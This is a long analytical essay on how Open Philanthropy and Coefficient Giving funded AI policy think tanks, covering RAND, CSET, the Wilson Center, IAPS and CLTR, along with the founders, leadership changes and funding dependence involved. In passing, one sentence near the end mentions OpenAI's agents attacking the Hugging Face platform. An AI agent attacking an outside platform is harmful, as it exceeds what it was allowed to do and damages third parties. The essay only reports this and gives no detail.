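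The last two gifts show what discretion can mean in practice. The $6 million for a single AI policy centre looks a lot like a project grant, despite its wording. Matheny and the funder may also have just wanted the same thing, and we can't tell which from a grant page. The 2025 gift looks more like real discretion, but it has a drawback for a funder concerned with AI, because the graduate school, now the RAND School of Public Policy, offers a master's degree in technology policy but also teaches people who will never work on AI. Open Philanthropy still counted the whole gift as work on AI risk.

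On 1 October 2025, RAND merged TASP with the Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats, to form the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). Nevo, who directs it, came from Google, where he led a team that used machine learning to forecast floods. He is known for work on protecting model weights, the numbers that encode what an AI model has learned. RAND's staff page lists Bill Zito as head of AI policy, Erich Devendorf as head of AI security and Henry Willis as head of biorisk. A RAND job advertisement, *Associate Director of Operations, CAST*, puts the staff at about 75 full-time people, less than three years after the two original centres started.

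CAST is part of the Global and Emerging Risks division, along with the centre on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence and the China Research Center, presumably the one that Open Philanthropy helped to start. RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026) announced the division's new head in March. Chorev, previously second in command of the State Department's policy planning staff, took over a division that Mitre had once run. Matheny, who oversees them all, was still president in October 2026. The AI work has therefore continued through one reorganization and a change of division head, but it has never had to continue without Matheny, the man the gifts were meant for. Any successor would find it awkward to close a centre of 75 people, but could easily let its work drift towards whatever the Pentagon will pay for.

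For now CAST has a good deal of freedom. RAND says that much of CAST's research is "independently initiated and supported by donors", including work on "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that might endanger all life on Earth. CAST also runs Canary with METR. Nevo says that AI models couldn't do much when the testing began three years ago, but that they can now work with automated laboratories to design and make potentially concerning products without any humans involved.

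This freedom to choose the question is probably the most valuable thing the RAND money bought. The researchers can study a danger before any agency has a budget for it, and publish the results under RAND's name, just as they would a study for the Air Force. The advantage should shrink as agencies start to fund the same research. Once the government is worried enough about AI-assisted hacking to commission its own work from RAND, a philanthropist who pays for that work mostly saves the government money.

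### CSIS and the Federation of American Scientists

Open Philanthropy gave CSIS a planning grant on AI accidents that was almost five times the size of its planning grant to CNAS, but has reported neither a result nor a decision to stop. If the planning led to a decision not to continue, the money may still have been well spent. The CSIS grant therefore can't count as a success or a failure of funding established think tanks.

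AI is one of several interests at the Federation of American Scientists, and the Future of Life Institute funded its AI project. The federation's newsletter about Congress, *Gil on the Hill February 2026* (2026), covered federal science budgets. If other donors will bring a respected institution into AI governance, Open Philanthropy's money might do more elsewhere. One project is weak evidence for that, though, and it is much smaller than what RAND built.

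### Is an old institution a safe home?

One argument for funding established institutions is that they last, though the Wilson Center is a counterexample. A young group may lose its founder or its only funder, whereas a fifty-year-old think tank will presumably still exist in ten years.

Congress created the Wilson Center in 1968 as a memorial to President Woodrow Wilson, and former officials of both parties ran it. Open Philanthropy started there about as cautiously as it had at CNAS. In 2018 it gave $400,000 for a series of AI policy seminars, which it hoped would inform the debate in Washington and help find influential experts. Two more grants followed in 2020, and Good Ventures then records $291,214 for a pilot of a training programme. The full programme got about $2 million over two years from January 2022. Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program (2022)* says the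 ultimate goal was to give policymakers more access to technical AI expertise.

The Center made the training part of its Tech Labs, free courses of six weekly sessions for government staff, with separate tracks for Congress and the executive branch. A course for congressional staff might begin with the basics of AI and move on to hands-on machine learning, national security and China. The Wilson Center counted more than 1,200 participants since 2016, but that figure includes courses on other technologies and the two years before Open Philanthropy's first grant.

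On 14 March 2025 President Trump ordered the Wilson Center to shrink to the legal minimum. Applications for its summer course for congressional staff were due to open on Monday 31 March. That day, according to The New York Times' *Workers at Wilson Center Put on Leave as Trump Seeks Shutdown* (2025), four members of Elon Musk's cost-cutting task force entered the offices. The Center's president, a former Republican congressman, resigned on Tuesday. On Thursday about 130 employees received orders not to come back. Five stayed because the Center's charter requires their posts.

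On 7 April, the Wilson Center (2025) told its members that it was no longer continuing with planned programming. The third of six sessions in that spring's AI course was due that Friday, so the last four almost certainly never took place. Open Philanthropy probably lost little money directly, because its two-year grant from 2022 had run out by early 2024, but it lost a working course and a network of graduates who could call on the Center's scholars.

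The Center survives in reduced form. Robin Bravender of E&E News called it "a shell of its former self" in *Think tank reorients after Trump squeeze* (2025). It has since revived a fellowship for congressional staff, which had 29 fellows in the spring of 2026 and is running another round this autumn. The fellowship has the familiar format of six sessions, with a certificate for anyone who attends five. But its subject is foreign policy, and the announcement (Wilson Center, 2026) doesn't mention AI.

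One part of the old Center, the Kennan Institute, fared better. It studies Russia and its neighbours, and had an endowment separate from those of the Center's other programmes. *Dismantled by DOGE, a Foreign Policy Center Finds New Life* (Kavi, 2025) reports that the Center handed over this endowment and that the institute reopened as an independent nonprofit with half its former staff. Grants of a couple of years at a time funded the AI training, which seems to have had no similar reserve. Kellee Wicker, who led the programme that ran the Tech Labs, took some of that experience to the Meridian International Center, another Washington organization, where she now runs a technology centre.

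Open Philanthropy could use seminars and a pilot to judge whether the Wilson Center could run a good course, but not whether the Center would survive a hostile president. The Center's age, reputation and Republican head did not protect it. Its structure had always made it vulnerable, because about 30% of its money came from Congress and the White House could fire its board members.

RAND and CNAS are private nonprofits, so no president can dismiss their trustees. RAND is still exposed to milder political pressure because federal agencies fund so much of its research. An administration that disliked its work on AI could cancel an unrelated contract. A new organization funded by private donations has no such contracts to lose.

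## What happened when the funder built a new centre inside a university?

Open Philanthropy gave CNAS about $900,000 over five years before committing millions. It gave CSET $55 million at the start, in January 2019, when the centre had a director and a founding team but no publications. With that grant, Georgetown University could already announce CSET as the largest centre in the country for AI and policy.

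Muehlhauser (2019), in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, announced the launch in two short paragraphs and sent readers to the grant page for the reasons. There Open Philanthropy set out its case and also its doubts, which funders rarely publish. (CSET's staff reviewed the text first, so any doubts too awkward to show the grantee are presumably missing.)

### The case for the grant

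Open Philanthropy expected that if AI research kept moving quickly, people would increasingly demand government action, such as large funding decisions or new regulations. The effects of that action would depend on details that were hard to foresee in 2019, so Open Philanthropy thought good advice to officials could matter a great deal.

Open Philanthropy also thought officials were getting the wrong kind of advice. It agreed with Danzig's *Technology Roulette* that national security and foreign policy circles often care too much about technological superiority. Being ahead of rivals doesn't prevent accidents or what Danzig calls emergent effects, which come from a whole system and can't be found in any one part of it. His example is the First World War. Open Philanthropy counted arms races among these effects, along with first strikes by a country that fears losing its weapons if it waits.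 It thought a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make such dangers much worse.

The last step was the claim that CSET's team was "uniquely well-positioned" to advise policymakers.

The forecast about demand has held up very well. The claim about superiority is plausible, but Open Philanthropy offered weak support for it, citing a report whose publicity it had paid for. Even if both are right, they are equally good reasons to fund RAND or CNAS. Only the claim about the team can justify a new centre, so the case for spending the $55 million depends mostly on that claim.

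The team looked strong. William Hannas had been the CIA's main analyst of open sources on Chinese science and technology. James Baker had spent 15 years as a judge on the appeals court for the armed forces, and Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before studying the Chinese AI industry from Beijing. But the argument depended most on Jason Matheny. Open Philanthropy had asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking about him and concluded that they respected him. It didn't name them because their comments were in effect job references, so outsiders can't check this part of the case.

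Open Philanthropy called the grant an excellent bet within its "hits-based" framework, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. This is a reasonable way to give money, but it makes any single grant hard to fault afterwards.

### What Georgetown supplied

Georgetown says it was chosen over several other leading universities to host the centre because of its role in Washington policy and its interest in the ethics of policy. CSET joined the Walsh School of Foreign Service, whose dean calls it the oldest school of international affairs in the United States. Matheny said the university's alumni network attracted him because many of its members work directly on policy.

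The university also supplied people. Ben Buchanan, who taught at the school and had written a book on cybersecurity and statecraft, became a CSET fellow. More than 70 students had worked as research assistants by the time of the 2021 grant, according to The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper.

The university's name probably helped CSET gain access, as RAND's name does for its researchers, but it guarantees less about the work. Universities usually leave the review of reports to the head of the centre, so CSET had to earn a reputation for accuracy on its own. But it had more freedom than a programme at RAND, where the director would have to compete with research on other subjects, such as Pacific air bases, for the president's attention. CSET also said its funding let researchers choose the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables.

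Within three years the centre had more than 50 full-time staff, had published over 120 reports, and had been cited by the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the National Security Commission on AI. The commission's citations are weaker evidence of influence than they seem, because Matheny was a commissioner.

The Hoya reported that CSET relied on organizations outside Georgetown for its money, and most of it came from Open Philanthropy. At the end of 2023, CSET (2023) listed Open Philanthropy as its only donor of $100 million or more, with the next donors at between $1 million and $6 million. If every other donor had given the most its bracket allowed, they would have given about $22 million together, and Open Philanthropy would still have provided more than four-fifths of the total. If they had all given the least, its share would have been about 95%.

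### The published worries

Open Philanthropy worried that the grant might be premature, because experts understood the risks of advanced AI so poorly that CSET might have nothing useful to say. Being early now looks more like an advantage. CSET points to its work on AI-written disinformation, published in May 2021, which it says gave policymakers an 18-month head start on ChatGPT. CSET has an interest in making that claim, and a head start only helps officials who use it. But a centre founded after ChatGPT would have been hiring its first analysts when officials already wanted answers. In 2023 CSET had 63 full-time staff and gave more than 300 briefings, which shows that officials wanted advice but not whether the advice was good.

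Another worry was that CSET might draw attention to AI and so lead to heavy regulation too early. Little in its record supports this. CSET's *Funding Policy* states that it does not advocate for policies, and its governance team has shown how agencies could address AI safety under existing laws. The closest counterexample is a 2025 article in which three of its analysts argued against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Whether that counts as harm depends on whether one thinks 2025 was still too early for heavy regulation.

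CSET's attention to security could also do harm by encouraging the fixation on superiority that Open Philanthropy wanted it to correct. It called its first spring symposium, in 2025, *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*. That is an odd title for a centre with this origin, though it may attract the officials who most need to hear about accidents.

Open Philanthropy also expected any new organization to run into serious problems, many of them unforeseen. This prediction is so general that almost any outcome would confirm it. CSET's main difficulties, the possible departure of its leader and the end date on its grants, have been easy to foresee. Of these, Open Philanthropy published a warning only about the leader's departure.

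### Matheny's departure

Matheny came to CSET from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies. He directed it from 2015 to 2018, according to Webiography's *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology* (2024), a repost of a news story from the launch. Before working in intelligence, he spent years in global health. Open Philanthropy believed that he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology and that he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible with the money available. It thought he combined this outlook with senior intelligence experience "to a unique degree".

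Open Philanthropy therefore warned that if he left, it would have to reconsider whether to keep supporting CSET and whether it still agreed with the centre's plans.

He left after about two years. He was still director in January 2021, when Open Philanthropy added $8 million, but by August he had moved to the White House. ARLIS, a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland, lists his posts there as deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, coordinator for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and deputy director for national security in the science office. In June 2022 RAND named him its sixth president (RAND, 2022), and he started on 5 July. RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022) describes preventing technological disaster as one of three early priorities, so he brought to RAND the concern that had attracted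 Open Philanthropy.

Matheny's departure was not clearly a loss for CSET. One of the centre's founding goals was to prepare staff for "key roles within the policy community", and he left the two-year-old think tank to lead White House policy on technology and national security. Open Philanthropy had in effect listed such a move as both a goal and a risk. A centre that is good at sending people into government will keep losing some of its best people, sometimes including the director.

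Dewey Murdick, CSET's founding director of data science, took over. Like Matheny, he had worked at IARPA, and he had also been deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security. If Open Philanthropy reconsidered its support, it did so quickly, because it recommended the $38.9 million grant that August. It said the grant was to add to its original support, particularly for work on security and AI. Murdick told The Hoya that the first money had been "basically a risk" and that the new grant was a validation. He had an interest in saying so, but the size of the grant supports him.

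### A person or an institution?

Open Philanthropy appears to have been backing Matheny himself. It said in advance that its support for CSET depended partly on him, and its large gifts to RAND began only after he joined.

The August 2021 grant is the best evidence against it. The original $55 million was meant to last until early 2024, so nothing forced a decision in 2021. A funder that cared only about Matheny could have let that money run down while it waited to see where he went next. Instead it committed more to CSET without him than the $32 million it later let him allocate at RAND. (It may have been planning the increase before he left, in which case the grant tells us less.)

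Open Philanthropy already knew the people it was funding, though. Matheny had chosen Murdick and Toner, and Open Philanthropy had assessed them in 2019 as members of the founding team. Muehlhauser investigated both that grant and the one in August 2021. So the second grant shows that Open Philanthropy could stay confident in the centre after Matheny left, but not that it would have had the same confidence in a director from outside his circle.

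Open Philanthropy most likely needed a particular person before it would start something large, and afterwards judged the organization on its work. This fits CSET and the start of the RAND gifts, but Matheny has not left RAND, so the second part is untested there.

CSET lost its founder about two years in, the risk that Open Philanthropy had taken most seriously, but the loss did little visible damage. The centre kept growing under Murdick, from just over 50 full-time staff to 63, and in 2023 it published more than 100 reports, commentaries and blog posts. A very large grant from Open Philanthropy had helped it through the change, and a new centre modelled on CSET might not do nearly as well if it lost its founder and its main grant in the same year.

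### After the large grants

CSET's later change of director came at a harder time, in the last year that the Open Philanthropy money was supposed to cover. Murdick had led the centre for about four years, roughly twice as long as Matheny, when Toner replaced him on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). She was still the interim director when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April 2026, but her title no longer included "interim" by that summer. Cara LaPointe, the new director of analysis, joined in autumn 2025. Of the seven founding team members whom Open Philanthropy described in 2019, only Toner and Hannas are still on the staff, although Sulmeyer remains an affiliate.

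The centre has shrunk by about a fifth since 2023, when it had 63 people. Toner described a team of 50 in autumn 2025, and CSET's *Our Team* page listed 49 in July 2026, not counting affiliates and non-resident fellows.

Murdick had already promised, in his letter for 2023, to diversify CSET's funding the following year, and in 2024 the centre made contact with more companies and philanthropists. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a twelve-month grant to CSET of $275,000 in October 2024. But Open Philanthropy's grants had averaged nearly $15 million a year, so replacing them would take more than fifty grants the size of Hewlett's every year.

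Open Philanthropy appears to have announced no grant to CSET since August 2021. CSET (2026) thanked 13 donors for gifts made in 2025, and Open Philanthropy was not one of them. Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, each gave at least $1 million. Eric Schmidt, Hewlett and two other foundations gave between $100,000 and $1 million each. Companies such as Apple and Leidos, a defence contractor, gave smaller amounts, as did Richard Danzig, whose report had supplied part of the case for founding CSET.

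These gifts total at least $2.4 million, but the total could be several times higher because the top bracket starts at $1 million. Employing 50 people would cost $10 million a year, assuming $200,000 each including overheads, which is a guess for illustration. If the gifts were near the minimum, CSET would have had to rely on other income or savings.

CSET may well have savings, and it could still be spending grants that Open Philanthropy finished paying before 2025. Coefficient Giving might also have made a grant that it hasn't yet published, or advised one of the other donors. So its absence from the 2025 list doesn't prove that it has withdrawn. If it has, that is some evidence against the idea that it follows people it trusts, because Toner is a former employee of the funder and the money did not visibly return when she took over.

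CSET's current donor list is not much help in working out how much Open Philanthropy gave. The top bracket began at $100 million in the 2023 report, but at $10 million in CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) and on its website in September 2026. Open Philanthropy is the only donor in the top bracket on all three lists, so someone who saw only the newer ones could easily think it had given a tenth of what it did.

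The $102 million may also not all have paid for think tank work. CSET ran a multimillion-dollar programme, led by Toner, that gave grants for technical research. One recipient, the nonprofit OpenMined, helped the British government test an Anthropic AI system in 2024 without exposing the company's secrets. Other donors may have covered some of these grants, so one can't simply subtract them from Open Philanthropy's total.

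CSET is acting as if it expects to stay open. In 2025 it set up an advisory board, whose members include Alan Estevez, a former under secretary of commerce, and it now runs a membership programme for companies, foundations and individuals. Toner used the change of leadership to review CSET's strategy. For 2026 she chose to do more work on the American and Chinese technology industries, the use of AI in national security, and the governance of the most advanced AI systems. She also started Project ATLAS, which uses language models to organize the world's scientific research.

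CSET is part of Georgetown, so it doesn't file the yearly public tax return required of an independent American charity, which would show its spending and reserves. Georgetown's own return covers too much to reveal the finances of a single centre. Outsiders can therefore see who gave to CSET in 2025, but not whether the donations were enough.

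## What does founding a new organization buy?

CSET chose its own subjects, but Georgetown gave it a famous name and an existing legal entity to operate under. A new independent organization starts without either. In return, its leaders are free from a parent institution with other priorities, which is a considerable advantage in a field that changes as fast as AI.

### The freedom of a small group

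IAPS began as a team at Rethink Priorities, a research organization. In June 2023 Aird, one of the team's two leaders, posted an update online titled *RP's AI Governance & Strategy team* (Aird 2023). He warned readers that he had written it quickly and left out most of the reasoning, because the alternative was no update at all. This was a forum post rather than a report, and RAND's researchers can presumably write those too, but it is hard to imagine an older think tank publishing an explanation of its strategy with that warning at the top.

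All 11 people on the team worked on AI. One to three people covered each of four subjects: computing power, China, the practices of AI companies, and American regulation. When a donor is paying, the head of an AI programme at RAND may have almost as much choice of topic as the leader of a new group, but the new group's leader can spend every salary on AI work without asking anyone.

A new group can also hire people for what they know about advanced AI, even if they have never worked in government. Aird had been a teacher and a stand-up comedian before going into research, according to Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*. One of his colleagues was studying how many advanced chips China could make or smuggle, and another was studying whether mechanisms built into chips could prevent dangerous uses of them. Aird's post called this field "fledgling",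 so there can't have been many senior experts to hire instead.

A small group can also release a paper as soon as its own leaders are satisfied. The team planned to issue new recommendations for AI companies every two to four weeks, which would be hard to do with the kind of review that RAND describes. But if the leaders miss a mistake, there may be nobody else to catch it.

The team could also change subject quickly. Most of its four lines of work had started only that spring. Public and official concern about AI had grown more than the team expected, so it moved towards domestic legislation and away from long-range strategy. Around the end of 2023 it relaunched as a think tank, IAPS. *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* listed three teams, and the separate team on company practices had gone.

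These changes took months rather than weeks, and Aird called most of his team's shifts small or moderate. Some of the flexibility also came from the terms of the funding. A programme with a three-year project grant has committed to a particular subject, whoever runs it, while RAND's president could reallocate a discretionary gift much as a new group reallocates its general support. Founding a new organization has the largest advantage when the alternative is a restricted grant to an older think tank, like the ones CNAS received.

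### The liability of newness

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that new organizations fail more often than old ones, and called this the "liability of newness". A new organization's members are often strangers to each other. It has to gather resources quickly, and it has no settled routines for dividing up work or rewarding people who do it well.

Before anyone at a new think tank can brief a senator, someone has to set up a payroll, recruit a board and sort out the organization's legal status. Its managers may have no management experience. Officials don't know the group's name, and it has no former staff in the agencies who might return a call.

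*New Venture Survival*, a review of the research, states the strong version of Stinchcombe's claim, that failure rates fall steadily with age whatever the period, place or type of organization. Many studies from the 1980s supported him, even after allowing for new organizations' tendency to be small. Other studies instead found a "liability of adolescence", in which new organizations were relatively safe while their first resources lasted and more likely to fail once those ran out.

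Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *"The liability of newness" revisited*, thought that researchers on both sides had started looking too late. Almost all of them had sampled from registers of established firms, which omit ventures that collapse before registering. Yang and Aldrich used a survey that screened 31,845 American adults in 2005 to find people who were just starting a business, then recorded what those people did month by month. Early failure was much more common than previous studies had found. Only a few of the founders' initial advantages lowered the risk. It mattered more whether they later raised more money, established routines and got outsiders to recognize the venture as a separate organization.

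These were businesses, and a think tank can survive without customers if a donor is willing to fund it, so the failure rates probably don't carry over. The idea of a honeymoon seems to carry over very well, because a grant of two or three years protects a new organization until a known date. IAPS and CLTR are both still in that period, so their survival so far is little evidence of how durable they are.

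A funder's list of grants has the same problem as a register, because it leaves out groups that fell apart before they could apply for money. Anyone who judges new organizations by IAPS and CLTR is looking at two that had already survived their early months.

### IAPS: a team before it was a think tank

According to Rethink Priorities, Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford had led the organization since 2018, when they were its only staff, and it had more than 60 staff by the time Wildeford stepped down as co-chief executive. It also works on animal welfare and global health. Wildeford became IAPS's chief advisory executive as well.

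Open Philanthropy arrived early. In July 2021 it gave Rethink Priorities a contract of $612,185 for research on AI governance, which Open Philanthropy thought might inform its own grantmaking. So the funder was at first a customer. It then recommended a grant of $2.7 million over two years to expand the research. (The totals given earlier for IAPS leave out this $3.3 million, because IAPS didn't exist yet.)

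IAPS never became fully independent of Rethink Priorities, which is its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that provides the legal status and administration a project lacks. IAPS says that the sponsor's operations department meets its needs and that it is accountable to the sponsor's board. Rethink Priorities' *Benefits and Perks* (2025) shows that the arrangement was still in place in December 2025, when the sponsor provided the staff's health insurance and holidays.

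IAPS therefore has an older host, in a sense, but it counts as a new organization here because the host provides a back office and hardly any reputation. A Pentagon official who has never heard of IAPS has probably never heard of Rethink Priorities either. But sponsorship removed much of the work that Stinchcombe worried about, because the staff already had a payroll and knew each other. The drawback is that IAPS answers to a board that also has to think about animal welfare.

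Credibility in Washington was harder to get. In 2023 the team working on American regulation planned to spend three months as consultants to contacts at think tanks, technical organizations and government institutions who had the "connections and mainstream credibility" to influence policy directly. This was a sensible way to begin, but it makes it harder to compare founding a new organization with funding an established one. If a memo from the team improved an older think tank's proposal, the think tank would have received the credit, and much of the team's work was not public.

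Aird also wanted the team to strengthen its own "brand" among people outside its usual network. Some staff brought a reputation with them. Shaun Ee, who came to lead IAPS's dealings with policymakers and industry, had coordinated cybersecurity policy for Singapore's public sector and worked at the Atlantic Council, an established Washington think tank, according to *Shaun Ee*, a profile by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). FAS's *Zoe Williams*, a profile of IAPS's acting co-director at the time, lists only experience at technology companies, where she led a language-processing project with 13 teams on four continents. These profiles on the federation's website lend both of them a little of its standing.

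IAPS now presents itself in terms of national security. Its *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* discusses protecting innovation and competing with adversaries, whereas Aird's post discussed catastrophic risks. IAPS works in three fields: the security of the most advanced AI systems, computing power, and international strategy. It has worked on export controls on chips from the beginning. Its newer interests include how autonomous systems affect the balance between cyber attack and defence, and how to steer automated research towards safety.

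IAPS is also trying to make up for its lack of alumni. It runs a fellowship and counts "cultivating policy talent" as part of its work. Former fellows who take government jobs could give it the kind of contacts RAND already has, but that takes years.

Meanwhile, IAPS has lost some of its own talent. MATS's page *Michael Aird* describes Aird as a co-founder of IAPS. He joined the forerunner of RAND's AI centre in its early months and helped the centre grow to more than 100 people. He now directs the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, another funder, and still advises IAPS. A new group's managers are untested at first, and once they have proved themselves, an older institution can hire them. Aird's move was a loss for IAPS, which also had to build an organization that could outlast its first leaders, though it may not have been much of a loss for Open Philanthropy, which was also paying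 for RAND's AI work.

### CLTR: two civil servants with contacts

CLTR approached the problem of credibility differently, because its founders had worked in government. Angus Mercer, a lawyer, had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development and had written speeches there, according to his profile by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). His co-founder, Sophie Dannreuther, had worked in seven departments and most recently at the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of the British government, according to her CSER profile.

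They lacked expertise in the risks themselves, so they turned to university researchers. In June 2021 they published *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks co-written with Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, and Jess Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher who had advised several government bodies on AI. That December CLTR hired Whittlestone to lead its AI policy work.

She was one of its first two employees. The other was an operations manager, hired, according to CLTR (2021), to manage its growth from two founders to six people by the following summer. Half of the first round of hiring therefore went to running the organization, work that IAPS could leave to Rethink Priorities.

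CLTR, whose office is in Whitehall, gains access to government by helping people who are short of time. Its founders thought that urgent political business kept ministers and officials from planning for distant dangers. CLTR offers them expertise and "extra hands". It also comments on draft policies and, according to the EA Forum, helps place outside experts in government. Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* lists the Ministry of Defence and the Cabinet Office among the bodies CLTR has advised.

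An American group might struggle to copy this. British civil servants mostly keep their jobs when the government changes, so a founder's contacts can last for years. In Washington, thousands of posts change hands with the presidency, so a think tank that relied on two former officials' contacts might find that most of them had left government.

CLTR has a wider range than IAPS, covering AI, biological threats and how governments manage risk in general. It once worked on climate change too, but now places extreme climate impacts and nuclear weapons outside its current focus. A funder that cares mainly about AI gets only part of CLTR's attention, but officials who find a small group helpful on pandemics may be more willing to listen to it on AI.

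### Founding a group and enlarging one

Open Philanthropy enlarged CLTR but does not seem to have supplied its idea, leaders or first money, although people sometimes describe groups like these as Open Philanthropy's creations. By June 2022 CLTR had received more than $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on extreme risks, and $100,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. Open Philanthropy's published support began in 2024, when CLTR had operated for at least three years. Open Philanthropy usually mentions earlier grants when it renews one, but it mentions none on the page for the 2024 grant.

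It is harder to say whether Open Philanthropy founded IAPS. It was paying for the team's research two years before Aird's post, and its money may well have allowed the team to grow to 11 people. But nothing public suggests that Open Philanthropy proposed turning the team into a think tank or chose who would lead it. It seems more accurate to call Open Philanthropy an early customer and the main backer of IAPS than its founder.

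Watney had worked at three older policy organizations before he co-founded the Institute for Progress in 2022, according to Coefficient Giving. New think tanks often rely on older ones to train their founders.

A funder that expands an existing group can examine its record first, and pays after the months when the group was most likely to fail. It also deserves less of the credit, because the group existed without it. The grant to CLTR bought growth and some security. If Open Philanthropy had found Mercer and Dannreuther in their government jobs and persuaded them to leave, it could claim a share of the credit for everything CLTR has done since, but it would also have had to pay for any similar pairs who failed.

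In practice, funding an organization and founding one can be hard to tell apart. The Coefficient Giving letter describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. That project became MATS, which now trains around 100 AI safety researchers at a time. The students had the idea and did the work, but a grant that early comes close to founding. MATS is a training programme, though, so its success doesn't show whether the same approach would work for a think tank that needs the trust of officials.

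### The turn towards filling gaps

Since late 2025 Coefficient Giving has been trying to do more founding in the strict sense. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a recruitment post by the head of its AI governance team, calls this "active grantmaking". The staff work out what organization would fill an important gap, look for a suitable founder, and persuade that person to take the money and build it. The post says the team has done this several times with great success, but it doesn't name the results.

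In its open *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, however, Coefficient Giving preferred research projects to take place at an established research institution or in close collaboration with one. It generally discouraged applications to create organizations with "broad or multifaceted objectives". By this standard, a new group with 11 people and four subjects, as the future IAPS was in 2023, would have looked overstretched. A first grant would typically be between $200,000 and $2 million a year.

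The call closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving explained that it would put more staff time into finding and addressing gaps itself. In May it explained further, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that its staff increasingly expected advanced AI to arrive soon and had not received good applications for many of the projects they wanted. The post says dozens of new projects need founders, including a credible scorecard of AI companies.

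One commenter asked why money was going unspent, and named five existing groups that he thought could each use another $10 million. Coefficient Giving replied that some groups want money from other donors, that some could spend more but not well enough to meet its standard, and that its staff didn't have time to check every grantee's needs every few months. The first two are good answers, but the third is a reason to doubt the new policy, which takes more staff time and so leaves some proven groups waiting for money. The policy may be right, but Coefficient Giving claims success without giving names, so outsiders can't check the claim.

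It may have a decent reason for leaving the names out. A think tank would have a harder time passing as independent if officials knew its funder had created it.

The best-documented case of the funder helping to start an organization is Redwood Research, which is a technical safety group rather than a think tank. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that the funder helped Redwood get started and gave it $36 million in November 2025. OpenAI later brought Redwood in to help analyse its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. But Redwood is older than the new policy, and Congress rarely needs another policy institute as much as a company needs technical analysts after a security disaster.

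The nearest candidate among think tanks is AVERI, which a former OpenAI policy chief launched in January 2026 to work out what independent safety audits of AI companies should look like. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of operations. The full $13 million would be about $460,000 per person per year, so starting a think tank is not always a cheap alternative to funding RAND. Coefficient Giving includes third-party auditing on its list of gaps, but it is one of at least eight AVERI funders, and there is no sign that the idea came from its staff.

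No new Washington think tank has publicly emerged from the policy so far. This may be partly because several of the published gaps are technical, such as tools for verifying international AI treaties, and the one about advising governments concerns neglected countries. Watney was also still hiring his American policy team when he started in July. Coefficient Giving has also recruited for this kind of work elsewhere, and its *Ben Goldhaber* describes a programme officer who joined in April after incubating organizations at the Future of Life Foundation.

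If think tanks come out of this, they may have less of the freedom that makes a new group attractive. Aird's team could drop a subject when circumstances changed, but a founder whom Coefficient Giving recruits to fill a gap starts with the subject already chosen. According to the recruitment post, staff reshape each project around the founder's strengths and views, which should help. But a founder who decides in the second year that the gap wasn't worth filling will have to explain this to the people who identified it and who decide whether to renew the grant.

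## Does either route leave the think tank independent of its funder?

A founder is not entirely free to drop a project if they must justify the decision to the people who control the next grant. A programme director at RAND has much the same problem if one donor pays for the programme. The problem is worse for either of them if the money would be hard to replace. The simplest measure of this is the dependence ratio, which is one funder's yearly grants divided by the recipient's yearly revenue.

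### Four dependence ratios

| Organization | Open Philanthropy's yearly rate | Yearly revenue | Ratio for the whole organization | Ratio for the AI programme alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | $14.0 million | $555.7 million (fiscal 2025) | 2.5% | At most about 60%, on a guessed budget |
| CNAS | $2.8 million | $14.1 million (fiscal 2024) | 20% | Perhaps 95%, judging by published grants |
| IAPS | $5.8 million | Not published | Over 50%, unless other donors give at least as much | The same |
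| CLTR | £1.3 million | Not published | About 90%, on a guessed budget | Unknown, because the grant also covers biosecurity |

The figure for RAND's revenue comes from its *Consolidated Financial Statements* for the year to September 2025. The $14 million is the average of the discretionary gifts over 2023–2025 plus one year of the Canary grant. Even in fiscal 2024, when Open Philanthropy awarded $24 million, its awards were under 5% of RAND's revenue. RAND depends far more on the federal government. Federal agencies supplied 92% of its American contract and grant revenue in fiscal 2025, which could be as much as 70% of its total revenue.

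The CNAS figure is based on a grant that began in June 2025 and revenue from the year before, the latest in ProPublica's *Center For New American Security Inc*, a collection of its tax filings. Losing a fifth of its revenue would hurt, but CNAS had net assets of $24.6 million in September 2024, enough to cover 21 months of spending if donors had placed no restrictions on them. It also survived a larger drop in fiscal 2018, when its revenue fell by 38%, and recovered the following year.

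Accounting may explain some of that fall. Under the rules RAND describes in its accounts, a charity counts the full amount of an unconditional multi-year grant as revenue when it is promised. CNAS received its first large AI grant two months before the end of fiscal 2022, and its revenue rose that year from $11.5 million to $18.7 million. If CNAS counted the whole grant that year, Open Philanthropy provided about a quarter of its revenue in 2022 and nothing in 2023. Spreading the grant over its three years gives a more sensible figure of 12%.

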